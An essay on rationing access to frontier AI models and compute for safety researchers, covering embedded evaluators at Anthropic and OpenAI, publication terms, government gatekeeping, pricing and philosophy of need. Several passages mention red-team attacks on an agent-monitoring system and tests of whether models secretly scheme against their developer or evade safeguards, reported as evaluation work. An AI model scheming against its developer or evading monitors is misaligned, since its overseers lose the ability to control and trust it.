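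Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and more freedom to publish than those in the lowest, who carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

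Six people may be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell works in an industry that sells security reviews, but six is still a small number for the job. Even so, small teams have found real problems. METR reports that in March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood published similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. Neither exercise provides much evidence about the parts of the companies that nobody had time to examine.

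OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward). It may also assess the company's monitoring.
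- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment late in training.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him,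 called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon.

The engagements are also short. Apollo's team of six has four months and Transluce has six weeks, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but will study a single training run, at least at first. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Eight days before the announcement, Apollo had argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access".

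OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with broader access. The dispute is partly about what the programme is for. Four expert teams with defined questions may well find important flaws, but a team that can look only where the company has agreed is less likely to find a problem the company has missed or would rather not discuss.

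### Who controls the findings

Access does the public little good if the evaluators can't report what they find. The terms differ widely, even within one company.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Company's control over publication | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general terms, November 2025 | Models due for release, and sometimes more | Written approval | Confidential information, including the output of unreleased models |
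| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Approval | Anything Anthropic does not approve |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Redactions only | Redacted passages, though evaluators can challenge them in public |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Narrowly defined redactions, with no veto over findings | Redacted passages, which METR can also challenge in public |
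| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Redactions | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Selected models and alignment tests | Redactions | Results about models that remain internal |

OpenAI's 2025 terms are especially restrictive for models that never go on sale. They treat a non-public model's outputs, and any work based on them, as confidential until OpenAI releases the model. An evaluator who finds a dangerous tendency in a model that OpenAI then keeps for its own use therefore needs the company's written permission to tell anyone.

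Apollo's terms are better in some respects. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But the rule on conversations is tighter, because Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

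The companies asked for more control than they eventually got. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

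In the cases that evaluators have described, companies had little removed from reports. METR (2025) made one material edit to its review of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, at OpenAI's request. It deleted a reference to an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper, and its conclusions stayed the same. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood revised their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

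However, they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected what they wrote and redacted. Better contract terms won't remove that pressure, because it comes from the evaluators' hope of being invited back. Readers will also find it harder to detect than a blacked-out paragraph.

Even when an evaluator is free to publish its conclusions, readers have to take some of them on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. METR tried to mark where this evidence had affected its judgement.

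### Governments as gatekeepers

In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluation teams "adequate access" to their models. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies must also consider the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions.

The Code does not explain what adequate access means in practice. In January 2026, researchers proposed a taxonomy to fill this gap, with preliminary access levels that correspond to the Code's different standards. They observed that external evaluators typically get too little model access, technical information and time. A company can provide plenty of one and too little of another. For example, METR and Redwood were already on site at OpenAI when they found that they were missing transcripts.

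The American government has used its influence to delay access. The UK's AI Security Institute had routinely tested leading models before release, but when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro.

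Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request and traced it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September, so American officials had either already cleared Astra or applied the policy inconsistently.

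The restriction did not last long. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported this the same day, with no comment from the White House or the companies. In Bloomberg's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said he was confident that the tests would go ahead, but warned that a country that depends on foreign technology can't count on such arrangements lasting.

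The institute's disadvantage was being foreign. Nothing in these reports suggests that American officials doubted its competence, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind. On 22 September, the day Claude Opus 5.5 came out, METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of the model. Earlier in the year, the US government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, which affects any safety group with an international staff.

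### The companies' reasons, and who picks the evaluators

Misuse and trade secrets are again the main reasons for limiting access, and embedded evaluation makes both concerns more serious. A thief with an evaluator's login details could misuse a model that has no safeguards, and according to Reuters, companies fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

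Evaluators attract attackers. In August METR disclosed that intruders had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

These reasons justify strong precautions, but the precautions can also hide bad news, because the facts a company regards as trade secrets may be the ones that show how risky its model is. For example, a detailed account of how a company trains its models would interest a rival, and may also explain why a model learned to deceive. Under every arrangement in the table, the company makes the first decision about what to remove.

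The company also chooses its evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften it without any censorship by the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but many of them value future access more than the fee.

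Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason. OpenAI, its client, considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays, and Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire is still closer to a contractor than to an auditor, because OpenAI recently wanted to own it and OpenAI's staff will be its main readers.

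Evaluators chosen by a company do not always write friendly reports. On 5 November METR published a review of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reports that the review prompted concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI without human help. All four of OpenAI's choices also have relevant expertise. But no one can make a company admit an evaluator it does not want. The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but doesn't say who should carry it out or how. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

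### Need, trust or usefulness

Of these schemes, only Project Glasswing selects mainly by need, and that need is for safe software rather than safety research. The EU Code is also partly based on need, because evaluators are supposed to get access adequate to the risks they are assessing. But this does little for researchers whom no company has appointed as evaluators.

Getting through the other gates depends on trust. Trusted-access schemes check whether an applicant is likely to misuse the model. METR reached Anthropic's highest tier after a series of published reviews, while SecureBio has to complete a narrower job before it can ask for more access. The British institute's early access depended instead on trust between governments, which its staff could do little to earn through good work.

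A project's usefulness to the company affects what evaluators may study once they have access. Goodfire's work should directly improve OpenAI's training, and the other assessments support the safety case OpenAI wants to make for its models. METR's broader survey would also have been useful to the public, but OpenAI did not agree to all of it.

This leaves out a researcher with an important question and no track record. She might suspect that a model behaves differently when it works for a rival of the company that built it. She runs no critical software, has no earlier reviews to point to, and is asking a question the company may not want answered. If the model is unreleased, a larger grant won't get her access either.

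## Why let price decide?

Much of what safety researchers want is for sale, including chip time and tokens for public models. The simplest way to ration them is to sell them to anyone who pays the market price. Economists have several arguments for doing this, but they have written little about access to AI models in particular, so the research examples here are illustrations.

### Other people's losses and scattered knowledge

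A price makes users consider what others give up when they take compute. Suppose a team wants to run eight H100s for 48 hours, the longest job the CAIS cluster normally allows. At October's transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the job would cost $1,052. A team that has to pay will ask whether a smaller model or half as many repetitions would answer its question. On a free cluster, the team pays nothing and the people behind it in the queue wait longer. A price that rose before conference deadlines would also give teams without a deadline a reason to wait.

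The same reasoning applies to tokens. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, but every extra user of a frontier model takes up chips. The essay *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, points out that leading developers have repeatedly reduced what they offer because they ran short of compute.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. It is scattered among millions of people, and no central planner could collect it. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

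Research teams also know things that a committee reading a months-old proposal doesn't. A team may know that a cheap open model would label its transcripts almost as well as a frontier model, that its experiment can wait until the weekend, or that its only engineer is leaving in March. When rental prices rise, a team that can wait has a reason to do so, without having to explain its decision to anyone.

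One American AI researcher surveyed for *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) made much the same case. The researcher wrote that government is bad at predicting what researchers will need, so it should give them funding and "let the users themselves determine what they need".

Hayek's argument is strong on how a team should carry out its work but weaker on whose work should come first, because a bid reflects the bidder's budget and leaves out most of the benefit to outsiders.

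### More chips on the market

Higher rental prices also increase supply, because firms with idle servers gain more by renting them out. Some AI start-ups were doing so by December 2026. When chips are handed out free through a queue, nobody outside the scheme has a reason to add more.

New capacity takes longer. During the spring shortage, a researcher who needed chips by June could do little except outbid someone. The supply response will probably ease a shortage over a few years, but it is unlikely to bring relief before a deadline.

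Suppliers can also offer cheaper computing services. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) explains that public cloud computing tends to be too expensive for research because it has to meet business customers' requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Basic research has less demanding requirements. A group that can restart a job after an interruption might accept a less reliable service at a lower price, and a supplier could make money by offering one.

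### Buying without asking

Donated credits can take months to arrive, but someone with money can buy tokens the same afternoon. Applications also take time to write, and most of that time goes into ones that are rejected. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the US National Science Foundation's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. If each proposal took 100 hours, applicants would have spent about 385 hours per award at the old rate and 526 at the new one.

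Applications don't necessarily favour poorer institutions either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer suggest that such gaps persist partly because universities that already do well can pay for proposal staff and free their academics from teaching, which helps them win again.

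However, most academics would pay for tokens out of a grant, which they would still have to apply for. Pricing saves them from applying again to each company and each cluster.

The best argument for paying may be that it makes safety researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. Suppose a team suspects that a company's model gives softer answers about its developer's failures than about a rival's. To get donated credits, the team must describe the project to the company, and it may hesitate to publish a harsh result if it hopes to get more credits later. If the team pays, it doesn't need anyone to approve the research question.

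This independence has limits, because a company can suspend a paying customer who breaks its usage policies, and someone who studies one company's closed model can't switch to another seller. Researchers who rent chips to study an open-weight model are freer because they don't need the developer's cooperation.

### Money instead of compute

The obvious objection to pricing is that an advertising firm will outbid a doctoral student with a $2,000 grant. Economists usually reply that donors should give underfunded researchers money and let them decide what to buy. Many researchers would agree. When Gelles and colleagues asked which resources would be useful for the government to provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff.

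Suppose a donor offers each of two teams either $10,000 in cash or $10,000 in credits from one company. Team A has designed an evaluation and set aside $2,000 for tokens from that company, but it still needs an engineer, at $100 an hour, to build the software that runs the evaluation. Team B has working software and wants to repeat a 500-question test, which costs $106.25 a run at GPT-5's launch prices.

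| Gift | Team A, short of an engineer | Team B, short of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | 100 hours of engineering | 94 runs, on any company's models at that price |
| $10,000 in credits | 20 hours of engineering and $8,000 in spare credits | 94 runs, on one company's models |

The credits buy Team A 20 hours because they free the $2,000 it had set aside. Credits are as good as cash up to the amount the team would have spent with that company anyway. Beyond that, they are worth whatever extra use the team can find for them. Team A could have a model write some of its software, for example, but somebody would still have to check the code. Team B does equally well with credits or cash unless it wants to compare models from different companies.

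Credits look better when the AI company is the donor and has idle chips, because serving a few more tokens then costs it much less than the list price. If the cost is 30% of that price, $10,000 in credits costs the company $3,000. With $3,000 in cash instead of the credits, Team B would get 28 runs rather than 94. Team A would get 30 hours of engineering rather than 20, so it would still prefer cash unless the spare credits saved it at least ten hours of work. When the company's chips are full, this advantage disappears, because each donated token replaces one it could have sold.

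Credits are also harder to divert. A team can spend a cash grant on travel or office rent, but it can use credits only on the company's models, though it might still use those to write an unrelated grant application. And a company that gives away credits may not be willing to give cash, which would leave the team to choose between credits and nothing.

### Is compute the bottleneck?

The advantage of cash depends partly on how many teams resemble Team A. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the best-known evidence in 2023. It comes from a survey run in the spring and summer of 2022, which Gelles and colleagues describe in detail.

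A survey drawn from a list of about 31,000 people who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI jobs in the United States received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, but only 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

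Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Those who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough in future. CSET therefore warned that handing out large amounts of compute could widen existing inequalities, since heavy users might be most eager to take it.

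This survey is now mostly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, fewer than 2% of the people on the list answered, and it covered AI research of every kind. Researchers in later surveys report tighter limits, but their answers don't settle the comparison with talent. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language-processing researchers, 57.4% said a lack of compute had kept them from running experiments, but 31.4% never or rarely thought more resources would make their work more valuable. These findings are compatible because researchers who can't run one experiment can still have plenty of other good ones to do.

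Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey that found a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The shortage is worse in some countries. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks.

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and analysed thousands of papers on large general-purpose models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, though total processing power correlated more strongly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports the finding in its title for papers at leading language-processing conferences.

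Citation studies can't show what the missing compute would have achieved. The projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips never became papers, and well-equipped universities also have reputations and networks that bring citations. Published figures may also understate compute use. Where Hao and colleagues could compare these figures with first authors' own accounts, 46% of first authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper reported.

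Within the safety field, too, some people think the shortage is of talent. A commenter discussing a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders quotes a statement from it that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint. But the distinction between talent and funding is becoming less clear as models do more of the work. A member of Apollo Research argues in *There Should Be $100M Grants to Automate AI Safety* that funders should encourage projects able to spend more than $100 million on compute or API budgets for automated safety research. Such a project would be buying tokens to do work that researchers would otherwise do.

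The surveys suggest that compute is the main constraint for a minority of AI researchers and an occasional one for many more. Safety researchers who test agents or automate their experiments probably belong to that minority, while those who mostly need engineers or time do not. This variety is a reason to give cash, because the donor doesn't have to guess which kind of team it is funding.

### Could donors pay the full cost?

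Giving researchers money works only if donors have enough of it. Even if companies sold their best internal models without a markup, philanthropists would need to be able to spend billions of dollars in the years when AI advances fastest.

Donations are growing. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than doubling its giving to AI safety in 2026, and another funder, Macroscopic, is more than tripling its own. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to give a great deal. Individual groups still work on a much smaller scale. The safety research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won commitments of just over $30 million in 2025. If it spent $30 million only on renting chips, it could rent about 1,250 H100s for a year at October's price, while a billion dollars would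 rent about 42,000.

Donors could probably pay for a lot of research at today's prices, but it is less certain that they could keep up as prices rise. *Cut Off* argues that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years, and that efficiency gains make last year's capabilities cheap without making the newest model any cheaper. Donors would also have to check what they were buying. Some people in the field already worry that experiments costing as much as a year's salary get less scrutiny than a new employee would.

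Selling to researchers without a markup can mean giving up revenue when chips are scarce. Suppose a batch of tokens costs a company $30 to produce and other customers would pay $100. Charging researchers $30 loses the company nothing if it has idle chips, but if all its chips are in use, it gives up $70 on every batch. A sale at cost during a shortage is therefore partly a gift. The company would have to limit how many researchers could buy at $30, and somebody would need a rule for choosing among them, as with any other gift.

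The loss could be far greater than $70 if the company wanted the same chips to train its next model or to run its own AI researchers. The claim is plausible when companies have spare capacity, but much weaker in a severe shortage, which is when its supporters expect access to matter most.

### Buying compute in advance

Donors could protect themselves against rising prices by investing in compute, or in assets whose value rises with the price of compute. Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on chips next year. If it buys chip-hours now at $2.74 each, it gets 3.65 million. If it waits and rents rise by 60%, it gets only 2.28 million. If rents fall by 35%, it gets 5.6 million. By buying now, the funder gives up the chance of a lower price but knows how much research it can support.

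This works for researchers who will need those chips. It is a poor hedge for anyone who will need tokens from a closed model, because in 2026 token prices fell while H100 rents rose. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, and suppliers may break contracts in a shortage. A funder that owned its chips would avoid the risk of a broken contract but would have to run a data centre.

A more ambitious proposal is to trade compute for access. A safety group that owned a billion-dollar data centre could refuse to rent it to an AI company unless the company opened its best internal models to outside researchers. But if the company could rent similar chips elsewhere at the market price, it would lose nothing by turning down the deal. The group would have to offer a discount, which would be the real price of access. For example, a 20 per cent discount on $1 billion in rent would cost the group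 $200 million.

The group would have more bargaining power in a shortage like that of spring 2026 than in December's easier market. It would have very little if a government had forbidden the company to share the model. If the negotiations failed, the group could still use the chips for experiments or rent them out, so the money wouldn't be wasted.

*Cut Off* proposes a similar bargain in which America's allies could offer cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual right to use frontier models. A company that broke the contract would lose power to an expensive data centre. Philanthropists have a weaker threat, because a company that only rents their chips can move its work elsewhere without losing a building it paid for.

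### Cheaper compute and the "safety tax"

Developers buy compute too, so a general fall in its price affects how they build AI as well as how outsiders study it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its level of safety determines its chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm all the developers. The "safety tax" is how much more a safe system costs than an equally capable unsafe one.

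Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

- performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is less than α/β.

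Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) buys four times as much compute and divides it as before. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 12.7 to 1, or about 93%. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to 6.4 to 1, or about 86%. Nobody knows the value of θ for future systems, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to make compute cheaper.

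The effect of subsidising one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. An enormous subsidy can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy may do harm if it leads a rival to cut corners to catch up, even when the favoured developer is somewhat more concerned about safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, rather than by proving them. The result for enormous subsidies also assumes that better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but not the size of the prize.

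In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead assumes that firms compete to sell tokens and that accidents grow in proportion to the tokens sold. A price cut that doubled sales would then also double accidents, unless firms made each token safer.

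The race model leaves out external safety researchers. If their work makes safety easier to achieve, it raises A or lowers θ for every developer that uses it. Cheap compute for these researchers could therefore reduce risk even where cheap compute for developers would increase it. This is a reason to give researchers money for compute rather than lower its price for everyone.

### Sellers who won't sell, and sellers with no rivals

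Price can't allocate access that a company refuses to sell, and *Cut Off* gives more reasons why a company may turn away a willing buyer. Serving a new customer may require the company to comply with another country's rules, and may strain its relations with the US government. If imitators train on a model's outputs, its developer could have only about six months to recover what it spent on research. A university's spending on tokens is too small to outweigh risks like these.

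A model's developer may be its only seller, and can then charge well above cost. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to produce. At $4, 100 customers would each buy a million, for a profit of $200. At $8, only 60 would buy, but the profit would be $360. The company therefore charges $8, and the 40 customers who would have paid twice the cost get nothing, even if the company has idle chips.

Competition limits this markup for researchers who use models as labour, because they can switch to a rival. It does much less for those who need to study a particular model. A company could serve some of them profitably by charging researchers $4 and everyone else $8, as long as researchers couldn't resell their tokens.

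## How does an urgent need differ from an intense desire?

If donors gave every safety researcher the same budget, differences in wealth would no longer distort the bids, which would mostly reflect how much each researcher wanted the tokens. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether strength of desire is the right measure when people compete for help.

### The monument and the meal

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim on other people for help with the monument is still weaker than the claim he would have if he needed help to get enough to eat.

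Almost any moral theory has to compare what different people stand to gain or lose. Scanlon calls a standard of comparison subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it relies on anything else. The example leads to an objective standard in three steps:

1. On a subjective standard, the man's own ranking decides how much each thing counts. He ranks the monument above the food, so his claim to help with the monument should be at least as strong.
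2. Most people think the claim to food is stronger, even if they know his ranking and don't doubt his sincerity.
3. They must therefore be judging by something besides his preferences, such as how bad it is for anyone to go hungry.

The man may be right that the monument is the most important thing in his life, and he can spend his own time and money on it. The question is what he can ask of others. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in 1986 when he wrote that anyone has a reason to want another person's headache to stop, but little reason to care whether that person climbs Kilimanjaro.

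Scanlon thought the reasons for the objective standard seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular", and he did not claim to have proved it right. The reasoning would be circular if urgent interests were defined as the ones other people ought to help with, because their urgency couldn't then explain why people ought to help.

Two decades later, Scanlon argued in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) that moral debates generally use measures of well-being shaped by ideas of what people owe one another, rather than the measure people would apply to their own lives. John Rawls, for example, compared people's shares of income, liberties and other basic goods. Two people with equal shares may lead very unequal lives, but Rawls left that difference out because he was measuring only what a society's institutions should provide. On Scanlon's later view, the standard is moral from the start, so people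 who disagree about what they owe one another will also disagree about which needs are urgent.

Urgency in this sense means importance and has nothing to do with time. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, notes that Scanlon uses the two words interchangeably. In ordinary speech an urgent matter usually has a deadline, but Porter argues that a deadline gives people a reason to act only if they could lose something important. A salesman who warns that an offer ends tonight hasn't shown that it is worth taking. When something important is at stake, Porter thinks urgency requires people to stop deliberating and commit themselves. A doctor who spends a day confirming a diagnosis while the patient's nerves die can deserve criticism even if the doctor then chooses the right drug.

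### What makes something a need

An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a long dispute about what separates this kind of need from a need for food. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the purpose, Y, matters morally. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, because the purpose of avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. For example, nobody asks why a baby needs a clean nappy.

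Harry Frankfurt, in "Necessity and Desire" (1984), sorted needs by how they depend on desire:

- A free volitional need serves a desire that the person could choose to give up. A stamp collector's need for one more stamp is an example.
- A constrained volitional need serves a desire that the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction.
- A non-volitional need does not depend on desire at all. A sick person needs medicine whether or not she wants it.

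Frankfurt thought that a free volitional need lacks the special moral force of the other two kinds, because only those involve harm that the person can't escape by wanting something else. On this view, even a very intense desire may create no strong claim.

Scanlon's monument example is a hard case for Frankfurt. A devout man may be as unable to give up his devotion as an addict is to give up a craving. His need for the monument would then be what Frankfurt calls a constrained volitional need, which seems to give it more force than Scanlon grants it. How bad the loss would be is therefore a better guide to urgency than whether the person could stop wanting the thing.

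Wiggins distinguished needs by how bad the harm of going without would be, how soon someone must act to prevent it, whether the need could change (entrenchment), and whether something else would do instead (substitutability). He counted a need as vital when going without would be seriously bad, the need was entrenched, and hardly anything else would do.

### Expensive tastes

In two 1981 articles on equality, Ronald Dworkin argued that people should have fair shares of resources and pay for their tastes out of those shares. If a society tried instead to make everyone equally satisfied, someone with a taste for champagne would need more money than a beer drinker to be as content. The society would have to give him more, even if he had deliberately acquired the taste.

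He treated illness differently. To decide how much medical care a society owes its members, he asked what insurance most people would buy if they didn't know what their own medical needs would be. A need then counts to the extent that people would have insured against it. The political philosopher David Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice* (2020), objects that this approach gives no independent weight to need.

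Miller also looks at what non-philosophers think. In a 1984 experiment, people divided a shipment of grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. One version said how much vitamin each recipient would get from each fruit. The other used the same numbers for how much pleasure each would get, as shown by the price they were willing to pay. In the vitamin version, an overwhelming majority gave both recipients the same amount of vitamin. In the pleasure version, the most popular choice produced the most total pleasure, although one recipient got twice as much as the other.

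Many participants were therefore content to let willingness to pay decide matters of taste, but not matters of need. In another study that Miller cites, people gave need more weight when distributing goods after a flood than in normal conditions. Surveys like these can't show who is right, but they suggest that people other than philosophers also draw this distinction.

### Does the greatest need come first?

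People who agree to distribute by need can still disagree about how to divide what is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one person is 1,000 kilocalories short of a day's food, another is 500 short, and there are only 600 to share. The encyclopedia compares two rules for dividing them, and the table adds two more.

| Rule | Share for the person 1,000 short | Share for the person 500 short | Still missing |
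|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 400 | 200 | 600 and 300 |
| Equal shortfalls | 550 | 50 | 450 and 450 |
| Greatest need first, until the two are level | 550 | 50 | 450 and 450 |
| Smallest total shortfall | Any split of the 600 | Any split of the 600 | 900 in total |

Proportional shares, which sound fair, leave the hungrier person with twice the other's shortfall. The rules differ more when some people benefit less from the same amount of food. Suppose the hungrier person absorbs only half of what he eats. Helping the neediest first would give him all 600, leaving him 700 short and the other person 500 short. Minimising the total shortfall would give him 100 and the other person 500, leaving him 950 short and the other person fully fed.

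Miller rejects strict priority for the greatest need because it could use up all the resources on tiny improvements for the worst-off person. He also rejects minimising total need, because it favours whoever is easiest to help. A compromise is to give extra weight to the needier person's gains, but enough cured headaches could then outweigh a kidney transplant. He concludes that no single formula covers every case. People care about how badly off someone is, how they compare with others, and how much good the resources would do, and how much each matters depends on the circumstances.

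### Objections to relying on need

People once thought of refrigerators and internet access as luxuries, and many now consider them necessities. Miller argues, in earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that a decent life requires different things in different societies. Literacy is a need in a technologically advanced society, for example, and whether someone can read is still a matter of fact. On this view, a need is more than a desire that society has come to expect someone to satisfy. But anyone can call a desire a need, so an allocator has to ask what would happen if the person went without.

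Trying to meet every need can also use up all available resources. Medicine keeps producing new treatments, so a health service that tried to meet every medical need would have nothing left for anything else. The usual reply is that needs can matter without always taking priority, and people in experiments seem to treat them this way. When one recipient of a medicine had contributed more to a shared task, participants gave some weight to that contribution, even though it meant giving him medicine he couldn't use while somebody else went short. This is a strange way to distribute medicine, but it shows that participants didn't give need absolute priority.

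Standards of urgency are contested, and applying them can be paternalistic. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who need exercise equipment for their health but would rather have an extension to their library. It would be strange to insist on buying the equipment. Defenders of need reply that the people affected can help decide what they need. It also matters whose money is being spent. Nobody else has to judge between the scholars' health and their books if the scholars already have the money. But strangers asked to provide it have to compare the request with other people's, and can't do that by the scholars' enthusiasm alone. This still doesn't settle who should decide when reasonable people disagree about urgency.

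Intensity carries information about value, which is probably the most serious objection to disregarding it when rationing resources for research. Someone who gives up a lot for a project usually sees value in it. The anthology *Preferences* includes two opposing views among its opening quotations. Rawls wrote that desires, "however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice", while William James asked whether any demand, however slight, ought not to be satisfied for its own sake.

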